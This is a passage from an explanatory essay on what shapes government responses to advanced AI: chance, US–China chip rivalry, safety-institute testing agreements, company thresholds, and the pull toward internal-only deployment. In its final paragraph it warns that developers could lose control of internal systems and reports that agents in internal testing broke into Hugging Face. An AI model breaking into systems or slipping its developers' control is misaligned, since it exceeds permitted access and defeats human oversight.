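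The response also depends on who holds office, and is harder to predict than party positions suggest. The Trump administration had publicly committed to leaving AI alone, yet it intervened after Mythos Preview. In ChinaTalk, Leicht attributes this partly to chance. Banks worried about hacking contacted the Treasury, which brought in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The resulting policy suited hacking, because defenders with early access to a model can fix their software before attackers get the model. Early access would help much less against new pathogens, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against everything a model might design.

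Leicht also thinks a government that has long ignored a problem is more likely to overreact when it notices. Weak preparation could therefore make the response slower at first and more abrupt later.

Rivalry with China slows any response that would restrain American companies, and speeds up controls on chips. The rivalry was already strong in 2023, since the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips the previous October, but DeepSeek's R1 made it more visible. Leicht argues that a pause would restrain one of the few fields where the United States is clearly ahead, while China used the time to improve its own chips. A treaty would also have to cover China's chip development, which inspectors would struggle to verify. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace as fearmongering, according to Leicht and Singer. Singer thinks Beijing's position may change if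 Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models, so a shock inside China could make agreement easier.

Safety institutes, company policies and laws mostly make the first response faster. The American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, so officials don't have to start from nothing when a new model arrives. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* treats those agreements as a sign that the government deferred to the industry's expertise. If so, the response may also be milder. Companies have thresholds for when to restrict a model, as OpenAI did with Astra, though a company can rewrite its own policy. Regulators can use existing laws at once, but politicians can also cite them as a reason not to pass new ones.

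Existing rules also affect where the danger arises. In ChinaTalk, Leicht warns that strict conditions on releasing a model encourage companies to keep their most capable systems for internal use, where someone could steal them or the developers could lose control of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing at the time. If a company uses the next breakthrough system only for its own research, rules written for public products may do little to control it.
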